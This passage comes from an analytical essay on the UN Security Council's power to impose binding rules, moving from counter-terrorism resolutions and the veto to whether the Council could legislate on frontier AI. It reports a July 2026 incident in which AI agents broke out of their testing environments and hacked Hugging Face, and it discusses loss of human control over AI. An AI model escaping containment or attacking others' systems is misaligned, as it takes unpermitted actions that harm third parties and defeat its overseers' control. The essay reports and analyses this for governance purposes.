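The United States had used these technologies since 2001, and its delegate said that "all countries, not just a few" would develop them. Egypt had tried to make the duties on booking data and biometrics depend on available funding, but obtained only non-binding language about assistance. It voted in favour but complained of "new and costly obligations on all States". By 2019, UN monitors counted just 65 states as generally compliant with the rules on both kinds of passenger data.

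### Have states accepted the practice?

Musmeci believes that the Charter originally gave the Council no power to legislate, but that states have since accepted such a power for terrorism. The argument relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which the way parties apply a treaty counts in interpreting it if their practice shows they agree on its meaning. Musmeci examined what governments said in the Council about Resolutions 2178 and 2396, and about Resolution 2462 of March 2019 on terrorist financing, which had 69 sponsors and passed unanimously. Hardly any of these governments criticised the Council for imposing general duties.

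Some states that had criticized Council legislation in 2004 later supported it. India and Algeria commended Resolution 2178. In 2017, Egypt wanted one paragraph of Resolution 2396 to be more compulsory, so that states would have to warn each other when they deported or released suspected terrorists. The meeting record shows that Egypt was asking for prescriptive language, although Musmeci reads its remark as a complaint about such language.

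There are also reasons to discount this apparent agreement. Egypt said it had doubts about the text but did not want to abstain or vote against a counter-terrorism resolution. Other governments may have voted for the same reason, and such votes show little about their view of the Charter. Of the states that had urged caution in 2004, Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland sponsored Resolution 2396, but Algeria, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran, Nepal and Pakistan did not.

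The speeches also came after the votes, when nobody could change the text. Musmeci suspects that some governments welcomed the resolutions because a duty to fight undefined "terrorism" helps them crack down on dissent at home. If so, those governments did accept the Council's power, but their reason doesn't make that power more legitimate.

Wang, by contrast, argues that the Council has largely refrained from legislating over the past decade because it learned from the objections to Resolution 1540, and that changes in world politics have made any expansion of its legislative power impossible. Mirzaei Yengejeh had gone further in 2016, calling it "almost inconceivable" that the Council would make law in this way again, but the Council adopted Resolution 2396 thirteen months later.

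Wang's claim is too strong for terrorism, since Resolutions 2396 and 2462 both fall within that decade, but it is much more accurate for other subjects. Since 2004 the Council has imposed comparable duties only in relation to terrorism, and Musmeci too concludes that states are less willing to accept them outside that field. The Covid-19 pandemic was a possible occasion in 2020, but the Council described it only as "likely to endanger" peace and security. That wording comes from the part of the Charter on peaceful settlement. The Council thus avoided the finding that Chapter VII requires, although it had called Ebola a threat to the peace in 2014.

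So the practice has narrowed to one subject on which the permanent members still agree. It may have stopped even there, since Musmeci's latest example is from March 2019.

### The exemption for peacekeepers

An earlier attempt to make general rules on another subject had failed. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court took effect on 1 July 2002. The United States had not joined and did not want the court to try Americans serving on UN missions. To press this demand, it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia on 30 June.

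Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, which asked the court to refrain for twelve months from investigating or prosecuting peacekeepers from states outside the treaty. Wang, like Talmon, counts it as legislative despite the time limit.

Wang lists nineteen states that objected in an open debate before the vote, including Brazil, Canada, India, Iran and South Africa. Six of them were on the Council at the time: France, Guinea, Ireland, Mauritius, Mexico and Syria. All six then voted for the resolution, probably because the alternative was losing peacekeeping missions. On the day of the vote, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa also wrote to the Council's president.

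The Council had declared its intention to renew the request every July for as long as necessary. It did so in 2003, but only by twelve votes, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In spring 2004, photographs appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan spoke against another renewal. The United States could not get the nine votes it needed and withdrew its draft in June. The exemption lapsed two months after the Council adopted Resolution 1540 without an end date.

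### Two drafts on weapons in space

In 2024 the Council considered two draft resolutions on weapons in outer space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids its parties, which include all five permanent members, to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. In April the United States and Japan proposed a resolution, sponsored by 65 states, that affirmed this duty. It would also have gone beyond the treaty by calling on all UN members not to develop such weapons for use in orbit.

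Russia and China wanted to add a paragraph calling for urgent measures to keep weapons of every kind out of space, and for negotiations on a binding agreement. The UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024) records that the amendment failed, with 7 votes for, 7 against and Switzerland abstaining. When the Council then voted on the original draft, thirteen members supported it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

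Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said the ban had been in force for 57 years and did not need to be reaffirmed. He argued that the sponsors had singled out weapons of mass destruction to hide their lack of interest in banning other space weapons. The American ambassador asked why Russia would veto a rule it claimed to be following. Kuramitsu (2024), in *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*, reported that the veto increased concern that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites.

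On 20 May Russia put forward its own draft, with China, Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria as co-sponsors. The draft kept the language on weapons of mass destruction and added the wider call to keep all weapons out of space. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9630th meeting* (2024), the vote was again 7 to 7, with Switzerland abstaining. The draft was two votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

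Its opponents gave several reasons. The United States called the draft a distraction from a Russian satellite designed to carry a nuclear device. It also said that four days earlier Russia had launched a probable anti-satellite weapon into the same orbit as an American government satellite. South Korea pointed out that many space systems have both civilian and military uses, which makes it hard to define a space weapon or to check whether anyone has broken a ban. South Korea and Malta both complained that Russia had rushed the consultations. Japan had objected in April that the treaty Russia and China wanted could not be verified and would not cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground, such as the one Russia tested in 2021.

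These objections had some merit. A rule against giving a private group a nerve agent is fairly easy to state, but a rule on space weapons is harder to write because a satellite that can approach another to repair it can also disable it. The positions also matched the interests of the governments behind them. Each side proposed a text that would constrain its rival more than itself, and each accused the other of preparing for war in space. In 2001 and 2004 the permanent members had made rules mainly about private groups, which had no vote in the Council, but the 2024 proposals covered equipment that the members themselves were building or suspected each other of building.

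Neither draft would have imposed a new binding duty on all states. The American and Japanese draft (UN Security Council, 2024) "affirms" duties the treaty's parties already had, and its new element was only a call. The Russian draft (UN Security Council, 2024) called on states to conclude a binding agreement in another forum. If the Council's members could not agree on these drafts, they were very unlikely to agree on an order under Chapter VII.

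By 2024, China and Russia were making an argument about legitimacy similar to the one India and Nepal had made in 2004, when they complained that fifteen governments were making rules for everyone. In April 2024 China argued that space security was a technical matter of vital interest to all 193 UN members, and belonged mainly in forums where they could take part as equals. Russia, a sponsor of Resolution 1540, said that a decision without all UN members would be a "blatant attempt to impose the opinion of Security Council members" on the rest. Japan quoted these words back to Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, in May, when he brought his own draft to the same fifteen members. Russia's change of position suggests that it was using the argument for convenience, but a government with a veto can block a resolution on these grounds, which Nepal could not do.

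### How a rule changes or ends

A Council rule can end on a date written into the resolution, as the rule in Resolution 1422 did. The Council can also change or repeal a rule with a new resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto.

The Council has used new resolutions mostly to add duties. Resolution 2178 built on Resolution 1373, and Resolution 2396 turned a request in Resolution 2178 into an order. The Council has been slower and less forceful in softening these duties. Resolution 2462, adopted eighteen years after Resolution 1373, was the first binding counter-terrorism text in which it asked states to consider how their measures affect impartial humanitarian work. The resolution didn't order states to exempt aid workers.

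States can also stop obeying. The clearest case is the sanctions on Libya over the Lockerbie bombing. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity, which included nearly every African state, declared that its members would no longer comply with them. In August the United States and Britain accepted a compromise they had long resisted, under which Scottish judges would try the two suspects in the Netherlands. The threat of refusal probably helped persuade them, because sanctions are much weaker when a whole continent ignores them. The Council suspended the sanctions the following April, after Libya had handed over the suspects.

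Mirzaei Yengejeh argues that refusing to comply is the only workable way to challenge a wrongful act by the Council, because no court can hear such a complaint. The thesis advises governments to say publicly that they consider the resolution unlawful and to find allies, so that the Council doesn't single them out for sanctions. Musmeci also accepts refusal as a last resort against a resolution that breaches the Charter.

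No comparable group of states has openly refused to apply Resolution 1373 or the later texts on terrorism. Many states have carried them out poorly, and Musmeci calls this the main sign of protest against the Council's increasingly detailed orders. That's hard to prove, because the UN reports Musmeci cites describe some states that lacked the skills to trace new payment methods and others that refused to share information because they thought the requests were political. A country without a passenger database may object to the rule or may not have the money, and if it says nothing, outsiders can't tell which.

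A state that quietly ignores a Council rule is still bound by it, and the Council can enforce the rule later. Even when many states neglect a rule, the Council can enforce it against a government its members dislike while ignoring the same failure by their friends.

### The reverse veto

A permanent member can use its veto to stop the Council from adopting a rule or from ending an existing one. The American lawyer David Caron called the second use the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article.

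The embargo on Iraq shows how much an end date can matter. In 1990 the Council cut off nearly all of Iraq's trade without setting one. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to loosen or lift the embargo, but the United States and Britain could keep it in place by refusing to agree. The Council lifted it only in May 2003, after the two countries had invaded Iraq and overthrown its leaders.

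The same voting rule gives opposite results for Resolutions 1373 and 1422, because one needs a vote to end it and the other needed a vote to continue:

| | Resolution 1373 (no end date) | Resolution 1422 (twelve months) |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council does nothing | The duties continue | The exemption lapses |
| To keep the rule | No vote needed | Nine votes and no veto, every year |
| To end it early | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |
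| One permanent member acting alone | Can keep it in force | Can stop its renewal |
| Seven members withholding their votes | Can block its repeal | Can stop its renewal |

If fourteen members wanted to add a definition of terrorism to Resolution 1373, or to replace its duties with those of the 1999 convention on terrorist financing, one permanent member that preferred to keep defining terrorism for itself could veto the change. The current text would then stay in force.

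With Resolution 1422, the United States was in the opposite position. It was the rule's main supporter and had a veto, but renewing the rule required nine votes. If the exemption had been open-ended, the United States could have kept it indefinitely by vetoing any repeal, whatever the other fourteen members thought after Abu Ghraib. The exemption had a time limit mainly because the court's founding treaty lets the Council suspend cases for only twelve months at a time, with a new request for each extension, rather than because the sponsors chose restraint.

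An end date also has drawbacks. A government may not want to spend money on a biometric system or a licensing office if the duty could expire in a year. Renewal also gives every permanent member a chance to block a useful rule or demand something in return for its vote. The Council has to renew the 1540 Committee's mandate, but not the ban on helping private groups to obtain chemical weapons. If the ban had come up for renewal in 2022, Russia or the United States could have ended it with a single veto.

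A longer term, such as ten years, would reduce this problem by giving governments time to build the necessary offices, and the sponsors would still have to defend the rule to a largely different Council. If the resolution lapsed, the national laws passed in the meantime would remain, and a treaty on the same subject would still bind its parties. For example, if Resolution 1373 expired, the financing convention would still oblige its parties to punish people who finance terrorism.

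The Council could also write into a resolution that it will end whenever any nine members request this in writing. The five permanent members would accept this condition by letting the resolution pass, just as they accept an end date, which answers the possible objection that it takes away their veto. The rule could then continue without a yearly fight over renewal, but one government could not keep it in force against the wishes of most of the Council.

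## Could the Council adopt binding rules on AI?

The Security Council has held formal meetings on artificial intelligence since July 2023, but its output on the subject has been mostly speeches, and it has never ordered states to regulate AI development.

### Three years of meetings

At the first meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres warned about hate speech and disinformation, and delegates asked for an ethical framework, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. The Council discussed AI again on 19 December 2024. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* reports that Guterres asked states to set up "international guard-rails" quickly and that Russia warned against rules led by the West.

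South Korea convened an open debate on 24 September 2025. Speakers called AI a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind, according to the Stimson Center. On 31 December, four of the Council's fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement that recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and promised to keep following AI. The Stimson Center notes that the statement took no position on how to govern AI, because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

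The Council's work on AI sped up in autumn 2026. On 2 September it held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. Three weeks later, France used its presidency of the Council to call a meeting of ministers on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

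The ministers had a recent case to discuss from July, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, briefed the Council along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and Bengio wanted a shared definition of an AI incident. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

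Council members set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November, Global Issues reports. On 24 November the Council held another open debate, on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Guterres told members they had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technology from destabilising the world. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also called for common baselines for frontier systems, agreed ways to check risks, and independent oversight.

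None of this binds a state. A debate creates no duty, however many ministers attend, and four members can't make a decision for fifteen.

### The resolution on hospitals

On 7 December 2026 the Council adopted Resolution 2840, on medical care in war, by 13 votes to none, with the United States and Russia abstaining. Massoud (2026), in *UN adopts resolution to protect hospitals in war zones*, calls it the first Council resolution on the humanitarian effect of new warfare technology.

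Two of its provisions mention AI or autonomous weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council adopts resolution on protection of medical care* (2026), the resolution "calls on" all parties to ensure that new technologies, including AI-enabled and autonomous systems, promote and do not undermine the protection of medical care. It also "affirms" that control and human judgment over lethal autonomous weapons are needed to comply with the law of war. Neither verb normally creates a new duty.

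The provisions that begin with "demands" are stronger. One demands that parties refrain from unlawful interference with medical facilities "including through digital means", for example by deleting patient information. This is the strongest language that applies to AI, although it doesn't mention AI. An army that used an AI agent to wipe a hospital's records would violate the demand just as if a soldier had typed the commands.

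Even if "demands" is binding here, it binds the parties to armed conflicts, and mostly to obligations they already had. Resolution 2840 requires nothing of a company training a model in peacetime or of the government that oversees it. The resolution mentions sanctions and other possible measures against those who attack medical care, but only as something the Council intends to consider.

### Could Resolution 1540 already cover AI?

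Some writers on AI governance want to build on Resolution 1540 because it already binds every state and has a committee. The least demanding proposal would treat AI as a "means of delivery" under the existing resolution, so it would not require a new one.

That reading covers very little, because the definition is limited to unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry the weapons. A drone built to spray a nerve agent qualifies, and the software that steers it could reasonably count as part of the drone. A chatbot that explains how to make the agent doesn't qualify, because it doesn't deliver the agent and its developers designed it for general use. Earlier drafts defined the term more widely, which is further evidence against a broader reading.

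"Related materials" is a better candidate, because the term includes weapons-related technology on a national control list. A government could list an AI model because it gives real help with designing a pathogen, then argue that paragraph 3 of the resolution requires controls on exporting that model.

The argument depends on whose national list counts, which the text has never specified. If each state's list counts only for that state, the duty adds little, because governments already control the models they want to control and can leave the rest off their lists. If one country's list counted for everyone, the United States could make its export controls binding on all states. It put advanced AI chips under export control in 2022, largely to keep them from China, so China would not accept the second reading. The 1540 Committee can't settle the question over China's objection, because it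 decides by consensus.

The resolution does already cover one kind of AI misuse. Its ban on private biological weapons applies whether someone develops them with the help of an AI model or a textbook. The Biological Weapons Convention also forbids its parties to develop such weapons. Amodei's narrow agreement would therefore repeat much of existing law, unless it also put duties on the companies whose models could help people make these weapons.

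### Extending it

The Council could instead adopt a resolution that adds AI to the subjects of Resolution 1540, or a separate one modeled on it. Resolution 2663 requires a comprehensive review, before December 2027, of how states apply Resolution 1540, which would be a natural time to propose either. The 1540 Committee could also write a voluntary guide on AI and weapons controls, like the one it approved on exports in 2025, though all fifteen members would have to agree to it.

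What might a binding text contain? The following draft is an invented illustration, and it comes from no government. In the preamble, the Council determines that the use of frontier AI by private groups to make weapons of mass destruction, or to disable essential services, is a threat to the peace. Acting under Chapter VII, it then decides that:

1. All states shall refrain from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to steal a covered model, or to use one to make such weapons or to attack power, water, hospital or banking systems.
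2. All states shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing.
3. All states shall control covered models and the specialised chips used to train them. They shall make developers protect the model's weights from theft, keep track of who holds large numbers of the chips, and license exports of both.
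4. A committee of all fifteen Council members shall monitor the resolution for two years. The Council calls upon states to send it a first report within six months.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The draft uses Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor. A "covered model" is one above a capability level that the Council would have to specify.

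### Is AI a threat to the peace?

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the whole draft depends on the finding in its preamble. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped" and recommends that the Council clarify them.

Whether the Council could adopt binding rules on AI depends largely on which danger it names. Biological misuse is the easiest case because the Council already treats the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to the peace. France argued in September 2026 that AI gives more people access to expertise that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. If France is right, a finding that AI-assisted weapons threaten the peace would only apply the Council's existing judgement to a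 new technology.

Cyberattacks are harder to fit under Talmon's test, which requires a reasonable connection with the use of force. An attack that cut off a capital's electricity during a border crisis would pass. The break-in at Hugging Face damaged a company, but nobody suggested that it brought two states closer to war. The draft therefore refers to essential services rather than hacking in general, though a government could still object that most attacks on banks are ordinary crime.

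Loss of control over AI raises a different problem, because it may involve no hostile person. Nobody was using Ebola as a weapon either, yet the Council found in 2014 that the outbreak threatened international peace, so it could legally make the same finding about runaway AI. But its weaker wording on Covid-19 shows that such findings depend heavily on what the members want at the time. Ebola was also a visible emergency in particular countries, whereas governments still disagree about how likely a serious loss of control is.

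In the General Assembly's 2026 debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. Supporters of a finding that AI threatens the peace could use these numbers to show that governments are worried. The numbers don't show that governments agree on the danger, since a speech about unequal access to AI counts the same as one about biological weapons.

The wording of the Council's finding would also affect what it could do later. A finding that *private misuse* of AI threatens the peace would justify measures against misuse. If the Council found that the *development* of frontier AI threatens the peace, it could later consider measures against the developers and the countries they work in. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the two governments would have a strong reason to reject the second finding even if they believed it.

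The Center on International Cooperation recommends that the Council use its existing tools better, through regular briefings and by adding AI to its work on particular countries, because it thinks a new committee or agenda item on AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than now exists. It does not suggest that the Council legislate. It also expects Council debates to help form customary law, as states keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control". This could happen over a long period, but custom depends on what states do as well as what they say, and two of the major military powers abstained on Resolution 2840, which contains a mild version of that idea.

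### Who would the draft bind?

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity acting without a state's "lawful authority" for the activity. A gang that steals an AI model clearly fits this definition, but it is much less clear that OpenAI or a Chinese developer does.

On one reading, a company has lawful authority only if the state has authorised the activity, for example with a licence. Many countries require no licence to train a model, so developers there would count as non-state actors. On the other reading, a company that operates openly under its country's laws already acts under lawful authority. Both readings are arguable, and a government that wanted to protect its developers would choose the second or issue them a licence.

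The choice matters less than it seems, because paragraphs 1 and 2 of the draft also require a forbidden activity. A developer that sells a coding assistant isn't stealing weights or trying to make a weapon. Four cases show what the draft would change:

| Case | Resolution 1540 now | The invented draft |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal group steals a covered model to sell it | Not covered | Covered |
| A private person uses a model to develop a biological weapon | Covered | Covered again |
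| A company's agents escape during testing and break into other firms' systems | Not covered | Not covered |
| A state's intelligence service steals a covered model | Not covered | Theft not covered; the developer's duty to protect the weights is |

The third case is close to what happened in July 2026, which gave the September meeting much of its urgency. OpenAI did not send its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a law against deliberate attacks wouldn't apply to the company. It might not apply to the agents either, because an AI agent is not obviously a "person or entity". A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would cover theft and deliberate misuse, but not accidents that the leading developers themselves might cause.

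The Council could fill this gap in paragraph 3 of the draft, since paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 already covers lawful companies. The draft could require states to make developers test their models, keep them contained during testing and report escapes. This would be a much bigger step, because the Council would be regulating lawful businesses' ordinary work. If the drafters kept the phrase "appropriate effective", the United States and China would each judge what was appropriate for their own companies.

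The fourth case has a different gap, because a ban on private theft does not stop governments from stealing. Frontier developers probably have more to fear from a foreign intelligence service than from a gang, though better security helps against both.

#### Which models, and which chips?

The Council had a treaty to copy from when it wrote Resolution 1373. It would have none for an AI resolution, so it would have to define for itself which models the rules cover. In November 2026, Guterres was still asking states to agree on common baselines.

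The Council could set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Such a number is easy to write into a footnote, but developers can reach the same ability with less computation as training methods improve. The Council would have to update the threshold regularly, and any permanent member could veto a change.

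A threshold based on capability would follow the danger more closely. The draft could cover any model that gives a person without specialist training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Someone would then have to test models for that capability, and governments have not agreed on who should do it. Amodei asked the Council for a system that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. A committee of diplomats modeled on the 1540 Committee, which records the laws states have passed, would not provide that system.

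Chips are easier to control than models because they are physical objects that pass through ports. Customs officers can treat them much like centrifuge parts, and countries with busy ports would again have more work than others. A model's weights are files that someone can copy across a border in hours without going through customs, so an export licence is useful only if the developer has good security.

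Open models are a further difficulty because no state can recall the copies once a developer publishes a model's weights. Paragraph 3 would have to either forbid the publication of covered models or exempt them, and an exemption would let anyone download what the rest of the paragraph is meant to protect. Forbidding publication, however, could take away models that defenders use. According to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself in July because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

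### The permanent members' positions

A draft resolution setting binding rules on AI would need nine votes and no veto. France and the United Kingdom are the most likely of the five permanent members to support it. With seven elected members, they could pass it if China, Russia and the United States abstained.

France has gone furthest in supporting international rules. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Council on 23 September that the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and to create a global mechanism for governing AI, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. His reported remarks do not include a call for a Chapter VII order.

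Britain agrees that companies can't be left to manage the danger alone. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the same meeting that Britain wanted a single set of global standards for safe development. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he planned to pursue them through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Britain has a veto in the Council but chose another forum, which suggests that it doesn't expect the Council to produce such standards.

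China's position is mixed. In September its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation and emergency response, and for firm action against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI (Yicai, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). On 24 November he said AI must always stay under human control and called for rules with broad agreement (Xinhua, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技*, 2026). Paragraphs 1 and 2 of the draft fit these statements quite well.

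Paragraph 3 does not. In the same November speech, Fu warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China also encourages open-source models, and it would probably see worldwide licensing of chips and weights as American export controls in another form. Fu called the UN the main channel for governing technology, but the UN also includes the General Assembly, and on space weapons China had preferred forums open to all members.

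Russia's deputy ambassador said on 23 September that the first task was to ensure human control over AI, and that each state should decide on the controls nationally. He also said that international dialogue must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Binding 193 states by a vote of nine governments is hard to reconcile with that position. But Russia sponsored Resolution 1540, so it has accepted such a vote when it agreed with the content.

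**The United States** has been the most openly opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in February 2026 that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He had told the Council the same in September 2025 (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). At the 2026 meeting he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Donald Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" that same week (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

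The United States objects mainly to global institutions, which leaves some room for agreements. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that Kratsios wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. A direct deal lets Washington choose its partner and its terms. The draft's committee would let fourteen other governments ask about American companies every year, and the United States would very likely veto a text that included that committee.

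### What could pass

A shorter draft would have a better chance of adoption. The sponsors could remove paragraph 3 and the committee, and keep the ban on support and the duty to pass laws. China has asked for action against terrorist misuse, Russia could apply the rule through its own legislation, and the United States would not have to accept a new international body. Agreement even on this draft is uncertain, because Russia and the United States both abstained on a hospital resolution that only "calls on" parties to take care with AI.

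The Council could also adopt AI rules as part of its counter-terrorism work, the one field where it has kept imposing general duties since 2004. It might order states to criminalize the use of AI to prepare a terrorist act. But without a definition of terrorism, a government could apply such an order to a dissident who used a chatbot to translate a leaflet.

Most of what remained in the short draft would repeat Resolution 1540. The main addition would be a duty to outlaw private theft of model weights, along with attacks on essential services where national law doesn't already punish them. American and Chinese companies both have models worth stealing, so both governments could gain from the ban on theft without restraining their own developers. Many countries can already punish this theft under hacking and trade secret laws, so the resolution would matter most in the few places where a thief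 could sell the weights without breaking any law.

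## Should AI rules rest on the Council's authority?

A ban on stealing model weights would place little burden on most governments, so few would mind if the Council imposed it. Limits on what developers may train are more contentious, because they would hold back a valuable industry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such limits, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group worried about the risks of advanced AI. The treaty is meant to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require inspectors to approve those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

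The draft treaty doesn't rely on the Security Council for its authority. It creates its own Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet, but their text is detailed enough to compare with a Security Council resolution.

### What the Council could add

The Council can act quickly. It adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the September 2001 attacks, while the nuclear terrorism convention took seven years to negotiate. AI treaties have made little progress. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that no such agreement existed a year later, when Volker Türk, the UN's human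 rights chief, made a similar appeal to the countries that host AI development.

The slowest part of any AI agreement would probably be the talks between the United States and China. A Council resolution wouldn't shorten those talks, because either country could veto it. Once the two agreed, though, a resolution would save the years it takes about 190 other governments to ratify a treaty.

A resolution would also cover countries that prefer to stay outside a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Limits therefore have to reach countries with no frontier developer today. Under a treaty, such a country could refuse to join and invite in companies that the treaty's members had restricted.

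The parties could prevent much of this without the Council, because the supply of chips is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Under the draft treaty, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone outside it. Without them, a country can't build a frontier data centre, whatever its legal duties. The Council's reach matters more for things that suppliers can no longer withhold, such as chips already sold and model weights already published.

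Even a Council resolution addressed to "all states" would not clearly bind the authorities in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China regards as Chinese territory. China could also veto any wording that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it admits the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

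Another advantage is that Council decisions prevail over conflicting treaties. Suppose a government has promised in an investment treaty not to interfere with a foreign company's data centre, and then has to shut down an illegal training run there. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a Council order would override the promise. A new AI treaty would override it only between states that had joined both treaties. This advantage is useful but probably not decisive, because many trade and investment treaties already make exceptions for security.

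Priority over other treaties matters most for the use of force. The draft treaty allows "Protective Actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including countries that never signed. Outside emergencies, parties must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb a data centre. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter. But that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and a training run isn't one in any ordinary sense.

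The parties to an AI treaty can promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but they can't waive the rights of a country outside the treaty. The UN Charter's ban on force would also override their agreement. The Security Council can lawfully authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace. This is probably the best legal reason to involve the Council in governing AI, but it supports using the Council to enforce the rules rather than to write them.

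### Where the Council fits AI badly

Resolution 1540 was meant to stop people who could be in any country, but most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, which can both veto sanctions against themselves. The Council could therefore enforce limits on AI training in most countries but not in these two, where the limits matter most.

The draft treaty has a similar weakness. Any party can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. A country can't refuse a challenge inspection, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of five sets of security agreements. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's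 41-member council vote within twelve hours to stop it.

The draft treaty partly makes up for this with routine checks. Before any training run above the lower threshold, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Each government would therefore have inspectors inside the other's data centres, whereas no Council committee has ever had inspectors in a permanent member's laboratories.

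#### Duties without a vote

A Council rule would bind 178 UN members that had no vote on it. Many of them already have little say over AI. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries were not represented in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) also finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important initiatives. The Stimson Center reports that at the Council's debate in September 2025, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria feared that Africa would become a "lab rat" for new technology.

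Under the draft treaty, even a country with no AI industry would have to find and declare every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a well-funded university could own a larger cluster. The government would have to know about that cluster, and about any company that quietly bought chips in small lots.

Treaties usually offer states something in return for joining. As Wasil and colleagues point out, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with peaceful nuclear technology, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supports peaceful chemistry. The draft AI treaty offers its parties chips that outsiders can't buy. A Council order binds states whether or not they get anything in return, so its sponsors have less reason to offer anything. Under Resolution 1540, poorer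 states could ask for help, but donors mostly ignored the requests.

#### Limits that go out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over two years a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today would take fewer than 10<sup>24</sup>, and developers could train it within the draft's limit. Over ten years, the length of the 1540 Committee's current mandate, the number would fall by a factor of about 59,000. Partly for this reason, the draft would restrict research into training methods that need fewer operations.

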